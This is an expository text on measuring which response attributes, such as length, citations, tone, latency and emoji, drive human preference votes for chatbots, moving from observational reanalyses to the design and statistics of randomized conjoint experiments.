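PRISM is unusually well suited to this kind of analysis because up to four models answered each participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated every response from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a reanalysis from October 2026, covers 29,347 of these responses and 1,396 participants. Its regression gives each conversation its own baseline, so the coefficients reflect only differences between responses to the same prompt. It also adjusts for the model and the response's position on the screen.

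The regression included twelve text features together. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, and lists and headings with 1.93 more. Refusals and phrases like "as an AI" were associated with 2.14 fewer. Cautionary phrases had almost no association with ratings. The association with length was stronger for long prompts and controversial topics, so no single number describes it.

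Later in each conversation, participants rated two samples from the same model. This comparison is stricter because differences in capability between models can't explain differences in the ratings.

| Feature | Different models, first turn | Same model, later turns |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | 1.84 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 | 1.12 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | −0.81 |
| Coherence | 1.58 | 0.83 |

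Confounding from better models writing longer responses probably explains some of the two-thirds drop in the length coefficient, but the data don't show how much. The other coefficients shrank too, most of them by a similar proportion. Two samples from one model are probably more alike in every respect than responses from different models, and people may rate them closer together for that reason alone. The same-model comparison also comes later in the conversation.

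The most important missing attribute is correctness, which nobody checked. The feature meant to capture factual content counted numbers and capitalized words, and it was almost unrelated to how factual participants found a response. Length was one of the features most closely related to how factual a response seemed to them. Either people took length as a sign of information, or the longer responses did contain more information. The example about rice has the same ambiguity.

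Before their conversations, participants had also scored the importance of several qualities, with helpfulness and factuality highest at nearly 90 out of 100. Length, formatting, refusals and two other features weren't in the survey, yet together they explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as seven features chosen to match it. People who called a quality important gave the matching feature only 0.09 points more weight on average, and the true difference could easily be zero.

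Part of this gap comes from poor measurement. When the researchers replaced the text features with other participants' impressions of each model, people favored models with a reputation for the qualities they had called important. Concrete requests were also informative, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later. But the reasons people gave for a particular choice followed their impressions of the response much more closely than its measurable features. Someone who says they chose a response because it was factual may be right that it seemed factual to them, without knowing that its length created that impression.

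All of these conversations date from late 2023, and the median response was 57 words long. How people reacted to an extra sentence then may be a poor guide to how they react to an extra page from a chatbot in 2026.

### Citations

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to newer kinds of response. It analyzes votes on answers to scientific questions from two datasets: SciArena, with 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA, with only 169 comparisons. The figures below are changes in a response's chance of winning, in percentage points, for a difference of one standard deviation in a given feature.

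| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of cited sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Length | −1.2 | +21.4 |

The paper concludes that people prefer more diverse citations but fewer of them. Diversity here is the entropy of the citations across sources, which is zero if they all go to one source and rises as they spread out. The coefficient for the number of citations compares responses with equal diversity, so the extra citations in that comparison mostly go to sources that the response has already cited. The result therefore doesn't show that responses should cite less. Citing eight sources once each, instead of four, increases both diversity and the number of citations, so the first coefficient raises the predicted preference and the second lowers it.

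Hou and colleagues say that their results "reflect correlations, not causal relationships". Their variance inflation factors were all below 2, so the measured features were distinct enough to separate, but features they didn't measure could still confound the results. For example, a model that understands the question may both cite a wider range of papers and get the answer right, and the study didn't measure accuracy. The researchers did run an experiment with language models acting as judges, but not with the human raters. When they changed the years or scrambled the titles in a response's reference list and left the rest alone, the judges' preference for the response fell by 6 to 20 points.

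### Attributes that nobody listed in advance

These studies could only find attributes that someone had thought to measure. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead derived attributes from the data in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, first posted in October 2025. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learned to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four were active for any pair. For each feature, one language model described how the responses differed in pairs where the feature was strong, and another checked the description on new pairs. A regression then estimated how each feature related to the votes, adjusting for length.

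Applied to seven datasets, the method found patterns that few people would have thought to test for. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset about values, emphasizing sustainability lowered it by 34. Raters were probably penalizing irrelevance, because the researchers read the responses and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. Hostility to environmentalism seemed an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of those raters described themselves as politically center or left. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to penalize sustainability even where it is relevant.

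The method makes overlooking an attribute less likely, but it finds only what the embeddings capture. Partly for this reason, Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, and they note that their features may not be causes. The method's first two steps don't need votes, so a developer can check overlap before paying raters by seeing which attributes differ within the pairs. In PRISM, these were mostly style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, where one model had instructions to write four responses with diverse values, the responses differed more in content.

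### Style-adjusted rankings

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula with a strength β for each model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a version of the ranking that adds terms for length and formatting:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β(A) − β(B) + γ × difference in length + similar terms for lists, headers and bold text).

The differences are proportional, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

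The style coefficients themselves depend on what else is in the formula:

| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Lists seemed to matter more than three times as much when length was left out of the formula, because responses with lists tend to be long. The formula also has no measure of useful content, and adding one might shrink the coefficient for length in the same way. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes a response both longer and better.

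An invented case shows what the adjustment does to the ranking. Suppose voters are indifferent to length but like worked examples, and including one adds 0.3 to the score inside the sigmoid. Across the site, half of the variation in length comes from worked examples and half from padding, and the two are unrelated. A regression that includes only length will give a coefficient of about 0.15 for the amount of text in one example. Three models are otherwise equal: one is always brief, one always adds a worked example, and one always adds padding of the same length.

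| Model | Lead over the brief model, unadjusted | Lead after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Adds worked examples | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Adds padding | 0 | −0.15 |

The adjustment removes half of the advantage the first model gained by being more useful. It also ranks the padded model below the brief one, although voters like them equally. Someone who dislikes padding may welcome that second result, but it no longer measures what voters prefer. The adjusted ranking is still useful as a guard against models that win by formatting alone, but it can't separate style from substance when the substance makes a response longer.

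*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from LMArena (now Arena), extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Arena describes this analysis as observational too, because cheerful responses may also be better ones.

### Slow servers as an experiment

Sometimes an outside event changes an attribute for reasons that have nothing to do with the response or the rater. Economists call such an event an instrument. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses busy days at companies that host language models, when everything takes longer, as an instrument for response time. A simple comparison of slow and fast responses would be badly confounded, because slow responses tend to be long ones to hard questions.

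The votes came from compar:IA, a public arena developed inside the French government. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the arena as widely used in schools and universities. Chen and colleagues first calculated how slow each response was relative to what would be expected from its model, length and amount of reasoning. Their instrument was congestion, measured as the average slowness of the same model's responses to other visitors on the same day. Congestion predicted a response's own slowness very well. One extra unit of congestion went with 0.94 extra units of slowness, where a unit multiplies the time by about 2.7.

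The method needs two assumptions. Congestion must be unrelated to who visits and what they ask, once the analysis adjusts for the date and the models. It must also affect people only through the time they wait. The first assumption is plausible, since prompts weren't longer on congested days and visitors weren't more experienced. The second is less plausible, because responses contained somewhat less reasoning on those days and an overloaded server may also have slowed the rest of the website.

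If both assumptions hold, the effect of waiting is congestion's effect on the outcome divided by congestion's effect on slowness. A unit of congestion lowered the share of visitors who asked a second question by 1.8 points, from a base of 23%. Dividing by 0.94, congestion's effect on slowness, gives a drop of about 2 points per unit of slowness. The difference in slowness between the two responses in a pair had no detectable effect on votes. Doubling the time a response took changed its chance of winning by somewhere between −5.4 and +1.4 points.

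That range is wide for a study with 324,029 conversations, about 80,000 of which entered the analysis of votes. It is wide because the instrument uses only the small part of the variation in the data that is due to congestion. For second questions, the standard error was five times as large as in an ordinary regression on the same conversations.

The website also came close to randomizing how responses appeared. To save money, it sometimes replayed a stored response to a repeated prompt, and a random number determined when. Replays appeared almost instantly, while new responses appeared gradually. Among responses to the same prompt, a replay lowered the chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. Among 265 texts with votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of the time when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant version superficial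 or incorrect. Vote datasets that don't record how a response appeared are missing a confounder larger than many of the effects in this section.

A server can change response time and display without changing a response's words. It is hard to think of a similar way to change only tone, length or correctness. A new system prompt might make every response friendlier from one day to the next, but it would probably also change what the responses recommend and how much they explain. The instrument would then affect votes through those changes as well as through tone, and the second assumption would fail.

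*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes using the randomness of the language model itself. The same prompt can produce a friendly response or a neutral one by chance, so every conversation is a small experiment. To use this method, a company has to save at least one response that the user could have received but didn't, along with its probability relative to the response the user did receive. If the probabilities aren't available, the company can draw more responses from the same model later and see how often they are friendly. The comparison is then valid even if different people ask different questions, because chance decided which response each of them got.

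This removes confounding by the rater, but the friendly response may also be longer or more detailed. Athey and colleagues define their effect to include whatever else varies with friendliness in that model's output. A company deciding whether to favor its model's friendlier responses may need exactly this quantity. Similarly, the 1.84 points for length in PRISM's comparison of same-model samples are roughly how much higher people rate the longer of two samples, including the effect of any extra facts or examples the model included when it happened to write more.

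## How does a randomized conjoint experiment estimate each attribute's effect?

In a conjoint experiment, researchers separate the effects of attributes that tend to occur together, such as friendliness and length, by randomly deciding whether each response will be friendly and, independently, whether it will be long. People then choose between pairs of these responses, and the researchers estimate the effect of friendliness by comparing how often friendly and neutral responses are chosen.

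### From marketing to causal inference

Conjoint analysis takes its name from a theory of measurement that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. Marketing researchers turned the theory into a survey method in the early 1970s. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Conjoint Survey Experiments* that having customers judge imaginary products on paper was much easier than building prototypes of cars or hotels. Each imaginary product, called a profile, was defined by its combination of attribute levels. Researchers usually picked a small set of profiles systematically. They then fitted a model of how people decide, often assuming that attributes don't interact, and a wrong model could produce wrong estimates.

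In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto recast the method in terms of potential outcomes. They drew the profiles at random and defined the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which researchers can estimate without knowing how people decide. In one of their experiments, 311 people chose between pairs of imaginary presidential candidates with eight attributes each. Participants saw fewer than 3,500 of the 186,624 possible candidates, but the researchers could still estimate that being Mormon rather than having no religion lowered a candidate's chance of winning by 14 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.

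### A design for AI responses

A conjoint experiment on AI responses could use these attributes:

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Citations | none, or sources cited |
| Length | about 100, 200 or 400 words |
| Correctness | correct, or one factual error |
| Tone | neutral or warm |
| Confidence | hedged or certain |

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 profiles for every prompt. For each pair, a computer picks a prompt, such as the question about cooked rice, and randomly draws a level of every attribute for each response. One response might be short, warm, certain and wrong, with citations, and the other long, warm, hedged and correct, without citations. Producing texts that match these profiles is itself difficult. The computer also randomizes which response appears on the left. The rater reads both, picks the better one and moves on to a new pair with a different prompt.

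A forced choice like this makes raters weigh one attribute against another. It can't show that a rater disliked both responses, so researchers often ask for a separate rating of each as well. The two measures usually agree, but Hainmueller and colleagues found that candidates earning $5.1 million a year got slightly lower ratings than poorer ones, even though they were chosen about as often.

Conventional conjoint experiments show each profile as a table of attributes. For AI responses, a table would reveal which response was correct, and the rater would judge a description instead of a response. Showing text avoids this but may shrink the estimated effects. Bansak and colleagues report that in a study of Swiss citizenship decisions, written descriptions gave effects in the same direction as tables but closer to zero, apparently because people were less attentive.

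Text also limits how many pairs each participant can judge. Bansak and colleagues found that participants in online panels can judge as many as 30 pairs of tables without a detectable loss of quality. At the lengths above, 30 pairs of responses would be about 14,000 words, or nearly an hour of reading, so eight pairs is more realistic.

### Defining the AMCE

Let Y(l, a, b) be 1 if a rater would choose a response with level l of the attribute under study and other attributes a, when the competing response has attributes b. Otherwise it is 0. The AMCE of changing the level from l₀ to l₁ is

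AMCE = Σ p(a, b) × { E[Y(l₁, a, b)] − E[Y(l₀, a, b)] }.

The sum runs over every combination of a and b, p(a, b) is the weight of that combination, and E is an average over raters.

To calculate the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of citations, you would take a response with citations, hold its other attributes and its competitor fixed, and find the share of raters who would choose it. You would then subtract the share who would choose an otherwise identical response without citations. You would repeat this for every combination of the other attributes and average the differences, normally weighting each combination by the probability that the experiment draws it. If citations matter more for some kinds of response than for others, different weights will give a different AMCE.

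Nobody can carry out this calculation directly, because it needs choices that raters never made. Randomization makes a much simpler one sufficient. The share of cited responses that raters choose in the experiment is

Σ p(a, b | cited) × E[Y(cited, a, b)].

The computer draws citations independently of everything else, so p(a, b | cited) equals p(a, b). Cited responses are therefore no more likely than uncited ones to be long, be correct or face a weak competitor. The AMCE is then the share of cited responses that raters choose minus the share of uncited responses they choose.

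### A worked example

Suppose 500 raters judge eight pairs each. That makes 4,000 pairs and 8,000 responses, about half of them with citations. Raters choose the responses with citations 54% of the time and those without 46% of the time, so the estimated AMCE is 8 percentage points. If all 8,000 outcomes were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 4,000 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 4,000) ≈ 0.011,

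or 1.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 5.8 to 10.2 points.

The 8-point effect is smaller than the advantage cited responses have over uncited ones in direct comparisons. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* that averages of this kind include pairs in which both profiles have the same level. Here, a cited response faces another cited one half the time, and cited responses must win exactly half of those comparisons. To win 54% overall, they have to beat uncited responses 58% of the time. Even if raters always preferred the cited response in a mixed pair, cited responses would win 75% of the time overall and uncited ones 25%, so the AMCE would be only 50 points.

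The 54% and 46% are marginal means, the average outcomes of all profiles with a given level. Reporting them avoids choosing a baseline, which is useful for attributes with more than two levels. Suppose raters chose 100-word responses 45% of the time, 200-word responses 54% of the time and 400-word responses 51% of the time. With 100 words as the baseline, the AMCEs would be +9 points for 200 words and +6 for 400, which makes it look as if length helps. With 200 words as the baseline, they would be −9 points for 100 words and −3 for 400. The marginal means show directly that raters liked the middle length best.

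Researchers usually estimate all the AMCEs at once with a linear regression:

choice = α + β₁ (cited) + β₂ (200 words) + β₃ (400 words) + β₄ (error) + β₅ (warm) + β₆ (certain) + residual.

Each term in brackets is 1 if the response has that level and 0 if not, and the levels left out are the baselines. β₁ is the AMCE of citations, even if effects don't add up in the way the formula seems to assume. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) gives a short proof. Independent randomization makes the indicators for different attributes uncorrelated, so the least-squares problem splits into a separate problem for each attribute, and the solution to each is the difference in means.

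Because a conjoint experiment randomizes attributes independently, its estimates depend much less on which attributes the regression includes than estimates from existing votes do, such as those from the style adjustment on Chatbot Arena. For example, leaving out length would change the estimate for citations only by chance. Adding attributes also reduces precision only slightly, since every response provides evidence about all of them.

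### What the raters have to do

The calculation relies on three assumptions, and long responses put each of them under more strain than short tables do.

The assumption of no carryover requires that a rater's choice in a given pair not depend on the content or number of earlier pairs. A rater who has read 3,000 words may start to skim, which could weaken the effect of correctness and strengthen that of length. Raters can also learn from earlier pairs. If two pairs ask about rice, the rater may learn the answer from the first and then spot an error in the second more easily. Using a new prompt for each pair reduces this problem. The order of the prompts should also be random, because otherwise a change in the effects between earlier and later pairs could come from the prompts rather than fatigue.

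To check for carryover, researchers estimate the AMCEs separately for the first pair, the second pair and so on, and test whether they differ. Hainmueller and colleagues did this in an experiment where Americans chose between imaginary immigrants. Needing an interpreter, rather than speaking fluent English, lowered an immigrant's chance of being chosen by 13 to 19 percentage points in each of the five rounds, and the variation between rounds could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Such a test can miss moderate changes because each round's estimate is imprecise. In the worked example, the standard error for a single round would be about 3.2 points. Researchers who find carryover can use only each rater's first pair, but the whole study then has that larger standard error.

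The method also assumes that swapping the two responses would not change which one the rater prefers. This assumption would fail if raters read the left response carefully and skimmed the right one, or if the second response seemed repetitive because the first had already made the same points. Researchers can check it by comparing the AMCEs for left and right responses. In the immigration experiment, the interpreter penalty was 15 points for the first profile and 17 for the second. A general habit of choosing the left response does less harm because each level appears equally often on both sides, so the difference in means estimates an average over the two positions.

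Random assignment, the remaining assumption, holds automatically if the software draws the profiles correctly and every response reaches a rater who judges it. The second condition can fail when responses are long. If impatient raters quit when they see two 400-word responses, the remaining choices in long pairs will come mostly from patient people, who may like length more. A similar problem arises if a language model often fails to write one kind of profile and the researchers drop those cases. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend checking that the attributes are unrelated to the raters' characteristics. For AI responses, it also helps to count how many pairs of each length raters opened but never judged.

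Even raters who satisfy all three assumptions are inconsistent. In 13 surveys that included replications of eight published conjoint studies, Clayton and colleagues found that people who saw an identical pair twice, moments apart, made the same choice only about 75% of the time. If every choice had a 15% chance of going against the rater's real preference, two choices would agree about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75). These errors would shrink an AMCE to 0.7 of its true size, because each one turns a win into a loss or the reverse. Without them, the 8-point effect of citations would be about 11 points. When errors are more common for some comparisons than for others, Clayton and colleagues' correction for them can also weaken an effect or reverse its sign. Researchers can measure inconsistency in their own study by showing raters one pair again later.

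### Raters and prompts as sources of uncertainty

The standard error of 1.1 points treats all the outcomes as independent, but they come from only 500 people. Someone who values citations will probably choose them in pair after pair, so eight choices from one person say less about raters in general than one choice each from eight people. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore recommend clustering the standard errors by rater. For a two-level attribute, the formula is

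SE² = G / (G − 1) × Σ s²,

where G is the number of raters and each rater contributes one value of s. To get s, you take the residual for each response the rater saw, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the average for that level. You divide it by the number of cited responses in the study if the response has citations, or by minus the number of uncited ones if it doesn't, and add up the results. Because the formula adds within each rater before squaring, a consistent taste for citations produces a large s and a larger standard error.

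Suppose half of the raters choose the cited response in 78% of mixed pairs and the other half choose it in 38%. The average is still 58%, but the clustered standard error is about 1.4 points instead of 1.1, and the interval widens to 5.3–10.7 points. Clustering also accounts for each choice appearing in the data twice, as one response's win and the other's loss. Clayton and colleagues think this duplication is unnecessary and suggest using one row of data per choice.

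Clustering standard errors by rater does not account for the uncertainty from using a small set of prompts. People may want sources in an answer to a medical question but not in a poem. If the AMCE of citations varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, an experiment with 20 prompts has an additional standard error of 10 / √20 ≈ 2.2 points.

| Number of prompts | Error from raters | Error from prompts | Combined |
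|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Recruiting more raters would not reduce the error from prompts, which matters whenever the researchers want to generalize beyond the 20 prompts they used. They can cluster standard errors by both rater and prompt, but 20 prompts are too few to estimate the error from prompts well.

Reusing the same texts causes a similar problem. If 200 raters read the same cited response about rice and it contains a clumsy sentence, all 200 will react to that sentence as well as to the citations. Writing several texts for each profile is usually better than collecting many more choices on one text.

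### Ruling out some combinations

Some combinations of attribute levels make no sense and have to be excluded. In the immigration experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues did not allow doctors without any college education. Similarly, if an experiment on AI responses added a 50-word level, those responses might have no room for a list of sources. Banning that combination makes citations and length correlated again, so the simple difference in means no longer isolates the effect of either one.

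In this invented case, the five permitted combinations are equally common:

| Length | Chosen without citations | Chosen with citations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 38% | not allowed | undefined |
| 200 words | 50% | 56% | 6 points |
| 400 words | 48% | 58% | 10 points |

Raters choose cited responses 57% of the time and uncited ones about 45% of the time, so the simple difference is 12 points. Part of this gap exists because only the uncited group contains the unpopular 50-word responses. The correct estimator compares cited and uncited responses of the same length and averages the differences, weighting each length by its known probability. Here it gives (6 + 10) / 2 = 8 points. A regression gives the same result if it includes terms for every permitted combination of citations and length and averages the coefficients with the same weights.

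The AMCE now covers only responses of 200 and 400 words, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of citing sources in 50-word responses. Hainmueller and colleagues mention the alternative of making implausible combinations rare instead of banning them. This keeps the effect defined for every combination, though estimates for the rare ones will be imprecise.

### Interactions

The effect of citations may depend on whether the response is correct. Suppose citations add 12 points to a correct response's chance of winning and 4 points to an incorrect one's. If half of the responses are correct, the AMCE is 8 points. The difference between the two effects, also 8 points here, is the average component interaction effect. Researchers estimate it by calculating the effect of citations separately for correct and incorrect responses and subtracting, or by adding a citations × correctness term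 to the regression.

Estimating interactions takes much more data. In the worked example, the standard error of this interaction would be 2.2 points before clustering, twice that of the AMCE, so matching the AMCE's precision would take four times as many raters. Published interaction estimates can be imprecise for this reason. In the immigration experiment, being a doctor instead of a janitor added 22 points for immigrants with no plans to work but only 7 for those with a job contract. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that people may have been thinking about who would need public benefits. But each estimate has a standard error of 6 points, so if the two are independent, the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 8.5 and could be due to chance.

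Interactions can also hide an attribute's influence altogether. If a warm tone adds 5 points to correct responses and takes 5 points from incorrect ones, its AMCE is zero. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, criticize researchers who conclude from an AMCE near zero that an attribute doesn't matter. They propose a test of whether it matters in any way at all:

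1. Fit a flexible machine learning model to the real choices and measure how much it relies on the attribute, including through interactions.
2. Draw new random values for that attribute, following the rules of the original experiment, and leave everything else as it was.
3. Repeat the measurement on the new data many times.

If reliance on the attribute is stronger in the real data than in almost all of the redrawn data, the attribute matters to somebody in some circumstances. The test remains valid even if the machine learning model describes people's choices poorly, because the researchers controlled the process that generated the new values. Ham and colleagues applied the test to the immigration data, where the AMCEs had shown little difference between Mexican and European immigrants, and found that people did treat the two groups differently. The test doesn't measure the size of the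 difference or which group it favors. Versions of it can also detect carryover, fatigue and effects of profile order.

### Many tests

The design for AI responses has six AMCEs, one for each level that isn't a baseline, and fourteen possible interactions between pairs of attributes. If nothing had any effect and the twenty tests were independent, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The immigration experiment had 41 AMCEs, so about two would look significant even if none were real.

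The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, a result needs p < 0.0025. The 8-point effect of citations would pass easily because it is almost six clustered standard errors from zero, but the correction can discard smaller effects that are real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, while Bonferroni limits the chance of having any. Adaptive shrinkage uses the spread of all the estimates to calculate how many are probably noise, and pulls the small, imprecise ones toward zero. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) cites a comparison of the three on simulated data that recommends adaptive shrinkage when researchers have little idea which effects exist.

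None of these methods can correct for tests that researchers ran but didn't report, so Bansak and colleagues recommend registering the planned analyses in advance.

### Stopping early

Checking the results every day and stopping once they are significant can produce false findings, even with a single attribute. Researchers may do this because raters are expensive and online studies collect choices continuously. Molitor and colleagues simulated conjoint experiments in which no attribute had any effect and tested one AMCE after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. The ordinary test gave a significant result at some point in about 35% of the experiments. Each check is another opportunity for a significant result to occur by chance, and a researcher who stops there doesn't collect the data that would show the effect fading.

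Their solution replaces the ordinary p-value with a running measure of evidence called an e-process. It resembles a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Someone who starts with $1 and has no edge has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long they play and whatever rule they use for quitting. Similarly, if the true AMCE is zero, the e-process has at most about a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Researchers can check it as often as they like and declare an effect the first time it gets there. For a single AMCE, the formula is

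E = √w × [ (1 + t² / (G − 1)) / (1 + w t² / (G − 1)) ]^(G/2), with w = λ / (λ + G).

Here G is the number of raters so far and t is the estimate divided by its clustered standard error, so the inputs are the same as for an ordinary test. The constant λ determines the sample size at which the method is most sensitive. For a planned sample of 500, the best value is about 60. The guarantee holds only if researchers choose λ before they look at the data.

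If the estimate for citations in the worked example stayed at 8 points, E would pass 20 after about 160 of the 500 raters. The matching confidence interval would run from just above zero to 16 points, which is enough to conclude that citations help, but not to say by how much. Studies that stop at the first significant result also tend to overestimate the effect, because they are more likely to stop when chance has inflated the estimate. Molitor and colleagues suggest that researchers who care about an effect's size should continue until the interval is narrow enough.

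The freedom to stop at any time makes the intervals wider. After all 500 raters, the interval would run from 3.7 to 12.3 points, compared with 5.3 to 10.7 for the ordinary one. Molitor and colleagues show the same widening in a real experiment in which 18,021 Europeans chose between asylum seekers. Ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of the 27 AMCEs, and the wider ones did so for 20, including the strongest effects. The effect of an asylum seeker's reason for migrating was clear after about 400 respondents, while the effect of coming from Syria took about 5,800. In simulations where the true effect was 25% larger than the researchers had planned for, stopping early reduced the sample by more than 20% on average.

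For a study with several attributes, the threshold has to rise with the number of tests. With the six AMCEs in the design above, a Bonferroni correction would raise it from 20 to 120. The guarantee also treats raters as the independent units, so it doesn't cover the uncertainty from using few prompts. An experiment that stops after 160 raters and 20 prompts may have established whether citations help on those 20 prompts, but the result might not hold for others.

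## What can an average effect hide about the raters?

The AMCE averages over raters as well as responses, and the raters may want opposite things. Because it combines the direction and strength of each person's preference, it can be positive even when most raters dislike the attribute.

### Emoji that most raters don't want

Suppose responses vary only in whether they have emoji and whether they include a worked example. The experiment randomizes both, and all raters prefer to have an example. For 60% of them, the example matters most, and they break ties by choosing the response without emoji. The other 40% first look for the response with emoji and use the example to break ties.

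Someone in the majority ranks the four possible responses, from best to worst, as example only, example with emoji, neither, and emoji only. Against a random competitor, these win 87.5%, 62.5%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the time, if a coin flip settles pairs of identical responses. The two with emoji average 37.5% and the two without average 62.5%, so this rater's individual AMCE for emoji is −0.25. For someone in the minority, the responses with emoji take the top two places and average 75% against 25%, which gives +0.50. The AMCE for everyone is

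0.6 × (−0.25) + 0.4 × 0.50 = +0.05.

Emoji therefore raise a response's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, although 60% of raters would prefer the same response without them. The pairs in which only one response has emoji show how this happens:

| Response with emoji | Response without emoji | Raters choosing emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Example | 40% |
| No example | No example | 40% |
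| No example | Example | 40% |
| Example | No example | 100% |

The response with emoji loses three of the four contests by 60 to 40 and wins the fourth unanimously, for an average vote share of 55%.

"Strength" here means how often emoji override the other attribute, not how much raters enjoy them. It therefore depends on what else the experiment varies, even if raters' tastes stay the same. If every response had an example, the majority could choose only by emoji, so their individual AMCE would be −0.50 and the overall AMCE −0.10. If the experiment instead added a third two-level attribute that the majority also put ahead of emoji, the overall AMCE would rise to +0.125.

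### The dispute over majorities

The political scientists Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik made this criticism of the AMCE with an example that Imai (2020) reproduces in *Conjoint Controversy*. Five voters choose between male and female candidates who are Republicans or Democrats. Three voters put party first and prefer a man if the parties match, while two put gender first and prefer a woman. A man beats a woman in three of the four possible contests, yet the AMCE of being male is −1/15. The emoji example has the same structure, but its AMCE is 1/20 because it includes pairs of identical responses. Abramson and his co-authors concluded that the AMCE is little help in answering many of the questions political scientists ask.

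The inventors of the AMCE and a co-author replied in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues). They accept that a positive AMCE does not show that most voters prefer an attribute, or that the attribute makes a candidate more likely to win. They argue that it correctly measures the attribute's effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote, whatever the voters' preferences, provided the experiment's voters and candidates match those of the election in question. Of the 82 articles on voting they reviewed, 87% used vote shares, or the equivalent for individual voters, as an outcome.

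They also defend counting the strength of preferences, using the example of handedness. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if two candidates were otherwise identical. A head count could then make handedness look more important than any policy. But real candidates differ in many ways, so handedness would almost never decide a vote, and its AMCE would be close to zero.

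According to Imai, the two sides agree on what the AMCE is and disagree only about whether it is useful, which depends on the application. The handedness argument is weaker for AI responses than for elections, because a developer can easily remove the emoji from a response and leave the rest alone, while a party cannot change a candidate's dominant hand.

### Which quantity a developer needs

| Decision | Quantity | Value in the emoji example |
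|---|---|---|
| Win more votes against varied competitors | AMCE | +5 points |
| Keep or remove emoji in existing responses | Share who prefer the same response with emoji | 40% |
| Win a majority of raters in as many contests as possible | Share of contests against responses without emoji that emoji win | 1 in 4 |
| Offer users a setting | Spread of individual effects | −25 points for 60%, +50 for 40% |

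A developer who wants a high win rate on a public leaderboard should use the AMCE, as long as the competitors in the experiment resemble those on the leaderboard. But using the AMCE to choose a default for everyone would make most users less happy.

The other quantities are harder to get from a conjoint experiment. To find out how often an attribute wins a majority, researchers must know who wins each possible contest. Bansak and colleagues calculate that with eight two-level attributes there are more than 16,000 contests between a man and a woman, so 1,000 people judging 20 pairs each would provide about one vote per contest. Researchers would need a statistical model to estimate the missing votes, and simulations suggest this is feasible.

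The share of raters who prefer an attribute is even harder to estimate, because each person judges only a few relevant pairs. In the emoji example, a majority rater might see four pairs that each have one response with emoji and one without. Even without making any mistakes, this rater has a 26% chance of choosing emoji at least twice, and would then appear indifferent to emoji or fond of them. Bansak and colleagues recommend estimating this share with a different design, such as a direct question. For a chatbot, it is probably better to show people the same response with and without emoji, because the priorities people stated in PRISM predicted their ratings poorly.

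### When the average is zero

If the majority in the emoji example were two-thirds of raters instead of 60%, the AMCE would be exactly zero, even though every rater cares about emoji. A larger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around zero.

The conditional randomization test, as Ham and colleagues call their comparison of the real data with random redraws of an attribute, can detect some effects that cancel out like this. If the attribute affected no choices, the real assignment would be just another random draw, and its result would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The p-value is therefore

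p = (1 + number of redraws that equal or exceed the real result) / (1 + number of redraws).

Whether the test can detect canceling effects depends on how it measures a model's reliance on the attribute. Ham and colleagues fit a regression with terms for each attribute, for pairs of attributes and for combinations of attributes with rater traits, and shrink the small coefficients toward zero. They then subtract averages across the attribute's levels from the coefficients that involve it, and add up the squares of the results. Squaring keeps opposite effects from canceling, as they would in an average if emoji helped with young raters and hurt equally with old ones.

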